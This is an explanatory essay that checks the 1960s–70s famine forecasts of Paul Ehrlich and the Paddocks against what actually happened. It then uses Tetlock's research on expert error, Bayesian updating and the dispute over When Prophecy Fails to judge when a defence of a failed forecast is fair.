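# How population-bomb forecasters defended their predictions after the Green Revolution

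## What the famine forecasters predicted and what happened

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several American writers forecast that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people, most of them in poor countries, within about fifteen years. The best known were the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, who worked with his wife Anne, and the brothers William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat. Famine on that scale did not occur, and the forecasters and their allies spent more than fifty years explaining why. The argument has continued since Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Judging their explanations requires comparing the dates and numbers in the forecasts with what happened.

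### The argument behind the forecasts

The forecasters were neo-Malthusians. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, and his modern followers believed it still would unless people limited births. New crops and farming methods put off the catastrophe in the nineteenth century (Kovarik 2026, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*). Two American bestsellers of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Henry Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*, revived the fear, and both influenced the Ehrlichs.

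In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich argued that after the Second World War medicine and insecticides had cut deaths in poor countries faster than before, while births stayed high. His example was Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954, mostly because DDT killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, so 30 births and 10 deaths a year per thousand people give growth of 2 percent, which doubles the population in about 35 years. Many poor countries were doubling their populations every 20 to 35 years, so they had to double their food supply in the same time just to stay as badly fed as they were. Ehrlich thought they would fail, and that famine, war or disease would then bring the death rate back up.

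Events in India seemed to support the forecasts. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the second drought hit the eastern state of Bihar especially hard. The United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India in 1966, which Ehrlich put at a quarter of the American crop. President Lyndon Johnson at times held back shipments to press the Indian government on farming and family planning. Bihar's government declared a famine in 1967, but relief grain and free kitchens kept deaths far below those of earlier Indian famines. The official count of just over two thousand starvation deaths is probably too low. The forecasters saw the episode as the first of the famines they predicted. Ehrlich cited figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) indicating that two bad years had wiped out a decade of gains in poor countries' food production.

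### The forecasts and their dates

The Paddocks published *Famine 1975! America's Decision: Who Will Survive?* in 1967. A 1970s radio programme in the LLILAS Benson archive describes how they chose the date. The US Department of Agriculture had calculated that by 1984 poor countries would need more food on easy terms than the United States had available to give away. The Paddocks took the department's figures, assumed slightly faster population growth, and got 1975. The shortfall was the difference between two large and uncertain totals, so a small change in one assumption could move its date by nine years.

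The department's date was for when American food aid would run out. *A Matter of Fertility*, the statistician Bruce Trumbo's review of the book, lists the several further steps in the argument from there to mass death. Poor countries had exploding populations and static agriculture. Several would reach a food crisis by 1975 and could not pay for the imports they needed. Only wheat would count for relief, and of the four large exporters, the United States had a history of giving it away, while Canada, Australia and Argentina did not. American farms could not grow enough for everyone, so Washington would have to choose whom to feed.

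To choose which countries should receive food, the Paddocks borrowed triage from military medicine, in which doctors short of supplies treat only the wounded whom treatment can save. S. D. S.'s *Book Review* of October 1968 reports that they classed India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless, expected Libya and the Gambia to manage without help, and recommended food for Pakistan and Tunisia.

Trumbo found the central theme plausible but the evidence badly handled. One diagram showed a steeply rising line for population beside a line for food per person, although food per person already takes population into account. The Paddocks had also drawn the food line plunging after 1965 with no apparent basis. They repeated with approval a professor's advice to discard statistics that contradict one's judgment, and they never defined what it would mean for a country to "survive".

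Newspapers picked up Ehrlich's forecast in December 1967 from a Reuters report on his article in *New Scientist*. The Montreal Gazette's *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967) reported that hundreds of millions would starve sometime between 1970 and 1985, and that the United States should stop sending food to countries such as India, where the imbalance was "hopeless". *The Population Bomb* followed in May 1968. The Ehrlichs drafted it in about three weeks from his lecture notes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, but only his name went on the cover. It sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

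The prologue of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He thought more food could save many lives, but would bring only "a stay of execution" without population control.

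Ehrlich hedged somewhat more inside the book. If the optimists were right, the existing level of misery would last perhaps two decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would arrive possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. He relied on two experts for his view of India. Raymond Ewell could not see how the country would feed another 200 million people by 1980, though it might manage by 1990 or 2000. Louis Bean believed that Indian grain production, then 93 to 95 million tons a year, would not rise for the next two or three years. Ehrlich endorsed the Paddocks' triage and called their book perhaps one of the most important of the age.

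Ehrlich revised the text in 1971, adding about 30 percent new material according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb*, and changed several of the forecasts. He now predicted that the hundreds of millions would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s". In 1968 he had written that at least three and a half million people would starve that year, a handful compared with the numbers a decade or so later. He raised that figure to at least ten million in every year of the 1970s and moved the far larger numbers to before the end of the century. He kept the prediction that the next nine years would probably tell the story, which moved its deadline from 1977 to 1980. He also cut the passage on India's prospects from the chapter on food, including its mentions of Ewell and Bean.

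In interviews and magazines Ehrlich went further than in the book. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* quotes him telling *Mademoiselle* in 1970 that the death rate would rise until "at least 100-200 million people per year" were starving to death during the next ten years. The same year he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Reason's *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000), a hostile but carefully dated collection of such statements, cites his piece for *The Progressive*, an imagined future history in which a "Great Die-Off" kills some four billion people between 1980 and 1989, 65 million of them Americans. The next sections consider how far that piece counts as a forecast.

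Peter Gunter, a professor at North Texas State University, wrote in 1970 that demographers agreed almost unanimously that famine would be widespread in India by 1975, across the rest of Asia and Africa by 1990, and everywhere but Western Europe, North America and Australia by 2000. William Paddock was becoming less specific about timing. In January 1970 he told a Rotary Club that the famines were "absolutely inevitable" and would come "sooner or later", according to The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970).

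Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. The *Mademoiselle* forecast is the easiest, because it gave a number and a period and set no condition. The 1968 prologue is nearly as firm, because Ehrlich ruled out the usual excuse in advance by writing that no crash programme could help. The Paddocks gave a year and named countries but gave no death toll. In the 1969 essay "Eco-Catastrophe!" Ehrlich attributed the dates to others, writing that some experts expected vast famines by 1975 and "more optimistic" ones expected them in the 1980s. Paddock's "sooner or later" set no deadline, so it could never be proved wrong.

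### Wheat in India

The Green Revolution was under way while the forecasters were writing. From the mid-1960s, farmers, mainly in Asia and Latin America, took up high-yield wheat and rice grown with fertiliser and irrigation. The wheat came from a programme that the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation had begun in the 1940s, when Mexico imported half its grain. Norman Borlaug, one of the programme's scientists, bred wheat with larger kernels and shorter stems. Tall wheat given plenty of fertiliser grows top-heavy and falls over before harvest, while short wheat stays upright and puts more of its growth into grain. Farmers therefore benefited from the seed only if they had fertiliser and a dependable supply of water.

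India had both in parts of the north-west, especially Punjab, where farmers could draw water from canals and wells. In 1966 the government imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed, and it guaranteed farmers a price for the crop. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Smithsonian magazine notes that wheat yields in India and Pakistan had doubled by 1980. By then, new rice varieties had followed the wheat.

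The forecasters knew about the new seeds. The Paddocks listed agronomy among the supposed panaceas that could not arrive in time. Ehrlich wrote, reasonably, in 1968 that it was too early to judge the new varieties, and in 1971 that they could gain at most "a decade or two". Bean's ceiling on Indian grain production was the first prediction to fail, when the total harvest passed 108 million tons in 1970–71. Ewell was about right that India would have close to 200 million more people by 1980, but wrong that it could not feed them. India had to import grain again after poor monsoons in the early 1970s, so it reached self-sufficiency less smoothly than its officials had hoped.

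### The famines that did happen

For a couple of years in the mid-1970s, the forecasts looked accurate. Bad weather in several large producing countries cut harvests from 1972, and by 1974 the world held only three to four weeks of grain in reserve, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, which also does agricultural research. Exporting countries' prices had doubled or trebled in two years. Time's *What to Do*, from the same period, reported that death rates were rising in ten countries south of the Sahara and in parts of Central America and rural India. The Paddocks published a new edition of their book in 1976 under the title *Time of Famines*.

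The shortage had causes besides population. Exporting countries had restricted the land under grain in previous years because surpluses were depressing prices. *Fear of Trying* (Berg 1975), a World Bank nutrition specialist's reply to the case for triage, lists this idled land and the low stocks among the causes of the crisis. Governments and farmers can reverse both in a season or two, as they did in this case.

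Many people still died of famine. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, a drought that began in the late 1960s led to a famine that peaked in 1972. Garcia (1981), in *Nature Pleads Not Guilty*, points out that the drought was no worse than some earlier in the century, which suggests that drought alone cannot explain the famine. In Ethiopia, officials concealed a famine in the early 1970s until there were too many deaths to hide. *Time* estimated that about 100,000 people had died but warned that nobody had reliable records.

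Famine struck Bangladesh in 1974, three years after its war of independence. Floods destroyed crops and jobs, the price of rice rose sharply, and the United States held back food aid over Bangladeshi trade with Cuba. The economist Amartya Sen later found that the country had more food per person in 1974 than in the years on either side of it. Labourers starved because their wages no longer bought rice. Estimates of the death toll range from the official 26,000 to over a million. The famine is hard to explain by simply comparing population with food supply, though a neo-Malthusian can fairly reply that crowding and landlessness had left those labourers with nothing to fall back on.

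Ethiopia's second famine, which television made famous in 1984, killed between 400,000 and a million people. Drought struck while the military government was fighting rebels in the north, and the government bombed markets, blocked relief and moved people by force. Cambodia's famine in the late 1970s resulted from war and Khmer Rouge rule.

Stephen Devereux, a British economist cited by Smithsonian magazine, estimated that famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s, with most of the deaths due to war. That is about one-fiftieth of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" can mean. It is also well below the toll of the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed at least fifteen million. The worst famine of the 1980s was in Ethiopia. The worst of the 1990s was in North Korea, where estimates range from several hundred thousand to more than two million dead, and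 the worst of the 2010s was in Somalia, where about a quarter of a million people died. War or an oppressive state played a large part in each of these.

### Death rates and chronic hunger

The world death rate is stronger evidence against the forecasts than counts of famine deaths, which are rough and may miss many people. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*, the rate fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90. If 200 million people had starved during the 1970s, their deaths would have added about 5 per thousand to the rate in an average year. Ehrlich's forecast in *Mademoiselle* was even higher. Roughly 48 million people died each year from all causes around 1970, and he predicted that starvation alone would kill two to four times that number annually. Part of the fall in the death rate reflects the youth of growing populations, but famine on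 the scale forecast would have outweighed that effect.

Hunger also kills outside famines. A famine is a surge of deaths in a particular place and time, while chronic undernourishment means going without enough food year after year. It kills mostly small children, by leaving them too weak to survive measles or diarrhoea. Ehrlich wrote that deaths from starvation were hard to count because records were poor, the hungry usually died of disease, and such deaths were undramatic. The estimates he cited were so rough that one source put annual hunger deaths at three and a half million worldwide, while another put them at five million among Indian children alone.

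The difference matters for the revised forecast of at least ten million deaths in each year of the 1970s, because Ehrlich based that figure on an estimate of all deaths from hunger. Devereux's count of famine deaths therefore cannot refute it. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That total covers four decades, whereas the prologue had predicted a comparable number of deaths within one decade, later extended to two. The total also conflicts with the forecast that later deaths would dwarf those of the 1970s. If ten million people a year did die in that decade, the remaining 100 to 200 million deaths would average between three and seven million a year over the next three decades.

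In poor countries, daily food per person also rose from an average of 1,932 calories to 2,650 while world population doubled, and the malnourished share of their people fell from 45 percent in 1949 to 18 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Earth Day* (2010). That is an opinion piece by an opponent of Ehrlich, and averages can hide people who get nothing, but the FAO's estimates of hunger show the same decline. About one person in four worldwide was hungry when *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, and about one in ten half a century later. The UN estimated that 8.2 percent, or about 673 million people, were hungry in 2024. A quarter of the 1968 population was nearly 900 million, so the number of hungry people has fallen too, though by much less than the share.

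### Which forecasts failed

| Forecast | Due | What was to happen | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddocks, 1967 | 1975 | Famine in several countries; India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving | None: no remedy could come in time | Failed for all three countries |
| Ehrlich, December 1967 | 1970–85 | Hundreds of millions starve | None: crash programmes would not prevent it | Failed |
| Ehrlich, 1968 prologue | 1970s | Hundreds of millions starve; world death rate rises | None: crash programmes would not prevent it | Failed on both counts |
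| Ewell, in Ehrlich's 1968 text | 1980 | India unable to feed 200 million more people | None stated | Failed on food, nearly right on population |
| Ehrlich, *Mademoiselle*, 1970 | About 1980 | 100–200 million starve each year | None stated | Failed |
| Gunter, 1970 | 1975, 1990, 2000 | Famine in India, then most of the world | None stated | Failed at every date |
| William Paddock, 1970 | "Sooner or later" | Great famines | None | Cannot be tested |
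| Ehrlich, 1971 prologue | 1970s and 1980s | Hundreds of millions starve | None: crash programmes would not prevent it | Failed |
| Ehrlich, 1971 text | Each year of the 1970s | At least ten million hunger deaths, far more later | None stated | First part unsettled; the later rise did not happen |

A forecast of births, on which the whole argument rested, also proved wrong. Ehrlich wrote in 1971 that there was no sign of most poor countries moving to lower birth and death rates as the rich ones had. But the world's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates held through her life, fell from about five in the 1960s to about 2.5 by 2010. Ehrlich expected well over seven billion people by 2000 "if something isn't done", and the agronomist Lester Brown also expected seven billion. The actual figure was about six billion. Ehrlich's condition partly excuses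 his error, since a good deal was done.

Several predictions did hold. World population grew enormously, much as the forecasters said it would. More restrained demographers came close with their 1963 projections, reported in The New York Review of Books, of 5.3 to 6.83 billion people in 2000. Ehrlich's general statement that "there will be famines" was true, and he was right that American grain surpluses could run down to a dangerous level, as they did by 1974. He also correctly expected farmers to use far more pesticide to grow more food.

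## How experts defend failed forecasts, and when a defence is fair

Most of the famine forecasts that had deadlines failed, but a failed forecast does not automatically refute the theory behind it. To predict when a famine will happen, a forecaster must combine a theory of population with assumptions about weather, crops, trade and government policy, and the error may lie in one of those assumptions. Some defences that blame an assumption are sound, but others would excuse any error. Telling them apart requires a standard applied equally to theories one likes and theories one dislikes.

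### Tetlock's studies of experts who were wrong

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in such explanations in the 1980s, while watching political advisers react to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups had predicted wrongly, and both explained their errors away.

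In 1998 Tetlock published two studies of professional observers of world politics, in a paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Both concerned close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly took a different course. In Study 1, experts tended to reject such claims when they threatened a favoured explanation of the past. Study 2 examined how specialists reacted once they knew the outcome of forecasts they had made about five years ahead. Those whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Both tendencies were stronger in people who scored high on need for closure, a questionnaire measure of how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity.

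A later chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), extended the work to other "belief-system defences", Tetlock's term for the arguments experts use to keep a theory after its forecast fails. Experts generally tended to be overconfident and to hold on to their beliefs, especially those who most wanted simple, complete explanations.

The largest study appeared in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Typically an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining, losing or keeping its strength at the next election. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance, and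 they did worse than simple formulas that projected the recent past forward. Events to which experts gave a 90 percent chance happened about 70 percent of the time, Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book*.

Experts' thinking style predicted their accuracy better than their politics or profession did. Using labels borrowed from the essayist Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many small ideas and revise them readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea. Better-known experts did slightly worse than obscure ones, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* on Overcoming Bias.

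These results are averages over a group, so they cannot show that any one person reasoned badly, including Ehrlich, who was famous and had one big idea. The study also had weaknesses. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock asked mostly hard questions, which left the experts few easy chances to beat guesswork. Collins adds that the experts had nothing at stake in the survey and may not have thought very hard. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part.

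### The catalogue of defences

*Expert Political Judgment* sets out seven defences. The examples below are illustrations from outside the population debate.

| Defence | What the expert claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast depended on a condition that never held | An economist who predicted that rapid market reform would enrich Russia replies that Russia never fully carried it out |
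| Outside shock | An event beyond the theory's scope intervened | A forecaster of steady growth in air travel blames the attacks of September 2001 |
| Close call | The predicted outcome almost happened | An expert who predicted Quebec's secession points to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point |
| Off on timing | The outcome is still to come | A supporter of the Iraq War who expected a quick success says that later events will prove the war right |
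| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast such things | A Soviet specialist whom the collapse of 1991 surprised says that politics is too chaotic to predict |
| Right mistake | An error in this direction was the safer one | An analyst who overrated Soviet power says that underrating it would have been worse |
| Bad luck | The odds were right, and the less likely outcome occurred | A forecaster who gave a losing candidate an 80 percent chance says that one-in-five events do happen |

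Tetlock did not think such arguments were always wrong, and the 2002 chapter treats their rationality as a question to investigate. A government may really have abandoned the reform, and one in five of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80 percent predictions should fail. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that a forecast that holds only "all else equal" is hard to refute, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

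Tetlock was suspicious of the defences because of who used them and when. Collins notes that experts often excused their own forecasts as near misses but almost never excused anyone else's that way. Experts who began the study confident in their skill sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end. If experts were simply reporting how close events had come to turning out differently, those who had been right would admit just as often that they had nearly been wrong.

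Tetlock also tested some of the defences. He adjusted the scoring to favour hedgehogs who said they had made the right mistake, and the foxes still scored better. Other hedgehogs argued that the questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would vindicate them. But the hedgehogs held opposing theories, so the long run could vindicate only a few of them. This objection does not show which few, so it cannot settle whether any particular theory will be vindicated.

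### How far a failed forecast should change a belief

Probability theory gives a rule for how much an outcome should change confidence in a theory. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome if the theory is true ÷ probability of the outcome if the theory is false)

Suppose someone in 1968 thought it 75 percent likely (odds of 3 to 1) that population growth was about to outrun the food supply. Suppose they also thought that mass famine within the decade was 80 percent likely if this theory was true and 10 percent likely if it was false. (The numbers are invented.) The decade passes without mass famine, which had a probability of 20 percent if the theory was true and 90 percent if it was false. The odds should therefore be multiplied by 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22, which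 makes them about 0.67 to 1. Confidence in the theory should fall from 75 percent to 40 percent, but not to zero, because a decade without mass famine was possible even if the theory was true.

Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far this rule required. When a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59 percent of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19 percent, according to Collins. In the example, a fox would come down from 75 percent to about 54 percent and a hedgehog to about 68 percent. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs instead became more confident.

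Collins describes two habits that help to explain this. Few experts asked, unprompted, how likely the outcome would have been if their own theory was wrong, which leaves out the denominator of the ratio. Many also misremembered their forecasts, believing they had given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and people who remember predicting an outcome see nothing to learn from it.

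Under the same rule, it can be reasonable to keep a theory after a failure. Someone who began with odds of 99 to 1 in its favour would end the same decade at 22 to 1, or about 96 percent. So the famine forecasters did not necessarily reason badly by still holding their theory in 1980. The question is whether they had good enough grounds for being so sure at the start.

### Three tests of a fair defence

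Most defences change one number in the calculation, the probability of the outcome if the theory is true. Suppose the forecaster now says that the new wheat was an outside shock, and that the theory, allowing for such shocks, always gave a 60 percent chance of a decade without famine. The ratio becomes 0.60 ÷ 0.90, the new odds are 2 to 1, and confidence falls only to 67 percent, which is 27 percentage points higher than it would be without the defence. Whether the defence is fair depends on whether the forecaster was justified in using the 60 percent figure.

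**Was the defence stated beforehand?** A forecaster who had published the 60 percent figure in 1968, before knowing which number would save the theory, could fairly use it in 1978. A defence first offered afterwards can still be true, for instance if new records show that an assumption was false, but it needs its own evidence. A defence is even harder to justify if the forecaster ruled it out in advance, as Ehrlich did when he wrote that no crash programme could prevent mass starvation in the 1970s.

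A fair defence must apply equally to successes. If a decade without famine had a 60 percent chance under the theory, famine had only a 40 percent chance. Had famine come, the ratio in the theory's favour would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.10, or 4, rather than the 8 that the original forecast would have earned. A forecaster who uses the 60 percent figure to excuse a failure must therefore accept the lower ratio for a success. Similarly, a forecaster who asks for credit because an outcome almost happened must give up some credit for predictions that only just came true.

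The Scottish doctor Archie Cochrane once tried this test on some cardiologists, according to Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, a post on the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. Cochrane was running a trial that compared hospital coronary units with care at home. The early results slightly favoured home care, but he first showed the cardiologists the figures reversed. They told him that the trial was unethical and that he must stop it at once. When he gave them the true figures and asked whether they wanted to close the coronary units just as urgently, nobody spoke. Small early differences are a poor reason to stop a trial in either direction, so the cardiologists' defence of their units would have been reasonable if they had raised that objection before they knew which side it helped.

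**Does the defence expose the theory to a new risk of failure?** Adding an assumption to a theory makes it less probable, since both must be true. The assumption can make up for this only by predicting something that a rival theory does not. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws required, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, but astronomers looked for it and it was not there. The two defences were equally fair, because each time he told people where to look.

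The opposite extreme is a remark attributed to the Roman physician Galen, also quoted in *Superforecasting*. He said his remedy cured everyone who took it except the incurable, who died. Death is then just as compatible with a working remedy as with a useless one. The ratio is 1 whatever happens to the patient, so no number of deaths can change the odds that the remedy works.

The off-on-timing defence, which Ehrlich also used, can resemble either Le Verrier's or Galen's. If the forecaster sets a new deadline, the passing of time can still count against the theory. Suppose that in each decade the chance of escaping mass famine is 60 percent if the theory is true and 90 percent if it is false. Each decade without mass famine then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by two-thirds. Four such decades reduce odds of 3 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 37 percent. A defender can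 therefore excuse one or two delays with a modest loss of confidence, but the losses add up. If the forecaster sets no deadline, the delay is not evidence for or against the theory.

Philosophers of science disagree about how strictly to apply such tests. Karl Popper wanted scientists to take refutations seriously, while Imre Lakatos allowed them to protect a theory's core as long as their repairs to the theory led to successful new predictions. *Theory-Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) argues that none of the leading accounts gives enough weight to what scientists lose by ignoring a refutation, such as the chance to work on something better. That loss grows with time, which is a reason to be more lenient with a defence in the first few years after a failure than after fifty.

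Forecasters who use the right-mistake defence concede that the forecast failed but claim that it was wise to act as if it were true. This doesn't make their theory any more or less likely, and whether the claim holds depends on how much harm acting on the forecast would have done. In *Beware The Overconfident Expert*, Gardner (2010) put that question to M. S. Swaminathan, the scientist who led the introduction of high-yield wheat in India. The Paddocks themselves expected that cutting off food aid to India would bring "immediate turmoil and possible catastrophe". Swaminathan agreed, and thought that it would have been a terrible tragedy. Gardner argues that triage made sense only if famine was certain, because if famine was merely possible, it was better to spend money on preventing it. A false alarm was therefore fairly safe if it led governments to fund crop research, but dangerous if it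 led them to stop shipping grain.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival camps settle all this in advance by agreeing on what each expects to happen and how much each will change its confidence if it is wrong. Some researchers have since tried to do this for disputes over AI risk. The famine forecasters and their critics made no such agreement in 1968, so anyone applying the tests now has to work out from the forecasters' publications what they had committed themselves to.

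### Cognitive dissonance and the flood that never came

The best-known explanation of why people defend failed predictions is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with the facts. People can relieve it by reinterpreting the facts. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter made the idea famous in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, and her small group of followers. Martin said that beings from space had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers beforehand.

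The researchers and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. When no flying saucer came, Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The members, who had mostly turned reporters away, now telephoned the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his co-authors concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have the support of fellow believers, will hold it more firmly after it fails and try harder to convert others.

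Much of this account now looks false. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the group had been seeking converts for months before the deadline. As early as April, Martin's messages had told her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her leading follower, published her prophecy in a magazine in September, although *When Prophecy Fails* reports that nobody printed it. On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

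Kelly also shows that the researchers helped produce the behaviour they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt, and his speech became key evidence for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began to write the message saying that the flood had been called off.

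The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades, and her followers later collected her teachings in 24 books, which contain no defence of the prophecy. Studies of other groups fit this outcome better than they fit Festinger's account. Kelly cites work on Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and in several cases reduced it. Some scholars of religion have replied that groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly answers that this is partly an illusion, because groups that collapse leave less behind for scholars to study.

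Kelly concedes that members kept up their belief for a few days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Laughead said afterwards that perhaps it was "our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it can also be read as rescuing the prediction by changing its meaning. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction but still believed in the spacemen. Kelly objects that belief in flying saucers was common in their circle and did not depend on Martin's prophecy. That is a fair criticism of Festinger, whose claims were about the prophecy itself. The distinction between a prediction and a wider belief matters for the famine forecasters, because a person can drop a date and keep the theory that produced it.

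The Debrief's report on the dispute, *Alarm Bells Went Off*, accepts that Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches but adds that not everyone thinks he has completely overturned the older work. Dissonance theory also rests on decades of laboratory experiments that do not depend on what happened in Martin's living room. Kelly's work undermines the narrower claim that true believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing and preaching harder.

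Gardner relied on that story in *Future Babble* (2010), which combines Tetlock's findings with *When Prophecy Fails* to explain why pundits stay confident after their predictions fail. Ehrlich is one of his main cases. Gardner argues that Ehrlich had staked his reputation and decades of work on the predicted catastrophe, and reinterpreted events to avoid the pain of admitting error. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on Gardner's "Future Babble"* complains that Gardner is not very critical of the psychology he summarises. Kelly's article, published fifteen years after Gardner's book, made that complaint look stronger.

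Ehrlich may have kept defending his theory to protect his self-image, but this is hard to check from outside. He would also have defended it if he had started with good reasons for high confidence and updated correctly, or if he thought a public retreat would weaken a cause he believed in. Even if he was protecting his self-image, that would not make his arguments false. If he said that Indian farmers were draining their groundwater, the claim could be tested by measuring the water levels in wells.

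Gardner warns that celebrity debunkers, including the economist Julian Simon, who bet against Ehrlich on metal prices, can also come to resemble the people they attack. They need the same showmanship to hold an audience.

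## The claim that the forecasts were scenarios, not predictions

Paul and Anne Ehrlich published their fullest reply to their critics in 2009, in "The Population Bomb Revisited", an essay in the *Electronic Journal of Sustainable Development*. They argue that the central message of *The Population Bomb* was right and had become more urgent, because the world had almost twice as many people as in 1968 and each additional person was harder to support than the last. They credit the book with bringing population into the environmental debate. They also discuss the Green Revolution and the fall in birth rates, and say that they had been too optimistic on some matters.

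In the essay, the Ehrlichs call the first lines of the prologue troublesome. They accept that the famines were smaller than they had expected and that hunger had not generally raised the death rate. They describe the book's three scenarios as its biggest tactical error and admit that these were far off, especially in their timing. But they deny that the scenarios were failed predictions, because the book had told readers that they were not predictions. They add that perhaps 300 million people have died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Both replies depend on the book's exact wording and need to be checked against it.

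### The three scenarios

Ehrlich presented his three scenarios, which covered "the next fifteen years or so", in the second chapter of *The Population Bomb*. He defined a scenario much as the American futurist Herman Kahn did, as a hypothetical sequence of events that helps people think about the future, especially by showing where a decision might change it. Kahn had popularized the technique in the 1960s, partly through his work on nuclear war.

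In the first scenario, floods and famine strike China, and food riots break out there and in India and Brazil. Chinese troops enter a war in Thailand in January 1973. The United States attacks their bases with tactical nuclear weapons, and China sets off five "dirty" hydrogen bombs in the sea off the West Coast. The fallout kills more than 100 million Americans.

The second scenario runs to 1980. By then famine has repeatedly swept Asia, Africa and South America, India has broken up into small warring states, and plague has killed 65 percent of Egypt's starving population. A general nuclear war makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable. The survivors in the south slowly die out, leaving cockroaches as the most intelligent creatures on the planet.

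Ehrlich meant the third scenario to be cheerful. The United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, much as the Paddocks had recommended. A new pope gives his blessing to contraception and abortion. Famine sweeps Asia, and the central governments of China and India disappear. The rich countries plan to rehabilitate the poor ones starting in 1985, when they calculate that "the major die-back will be over". Perhaps half a billion people starve. Ehrlich called this a fifth of the world's population, although nine pages earlier he had correctly put the same number at one person in seven. He doubted that Americans were mature enough to bring about even this scenario, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

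### The disclaimer on page 72

Ehrlich introduced his three scenarios as "just possibilities, not predictions", and wrote that none would come true as stated. Anyone who counts the 100 million dead Americans as a failed forecast is misreading him. The Ehrlichs' complaint about such readers has some basis. In 2007 a blogger who collects old visions of the future reprinted the first scenario, called it "bizarrely specific" and said that Ehrlich had "some crazy ideas about the future". The post quotes part of the disclaimer, so the blogger had evidently seen it.

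In 2009 the Ehrlichs quoted only the part of the book's disclaimer that said none of the scenarios would come true as stated. In the rest of that sentence, Ehrlich wrote that the scenarios illustrate the sort of disasters that "will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades", so he was disclaiming the details but still predicting disasters of that kind.

This position is consistent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster imagines twenty routes to mass famine, only one of which can happen, and gives each a 4 percent chance. The forecaster can truthfully say that any particular route almost certainly won't happen and still believe that mass famine is 80 percent likely, so the disclaimer about individual routes doesn't weaken the forecast of famine.

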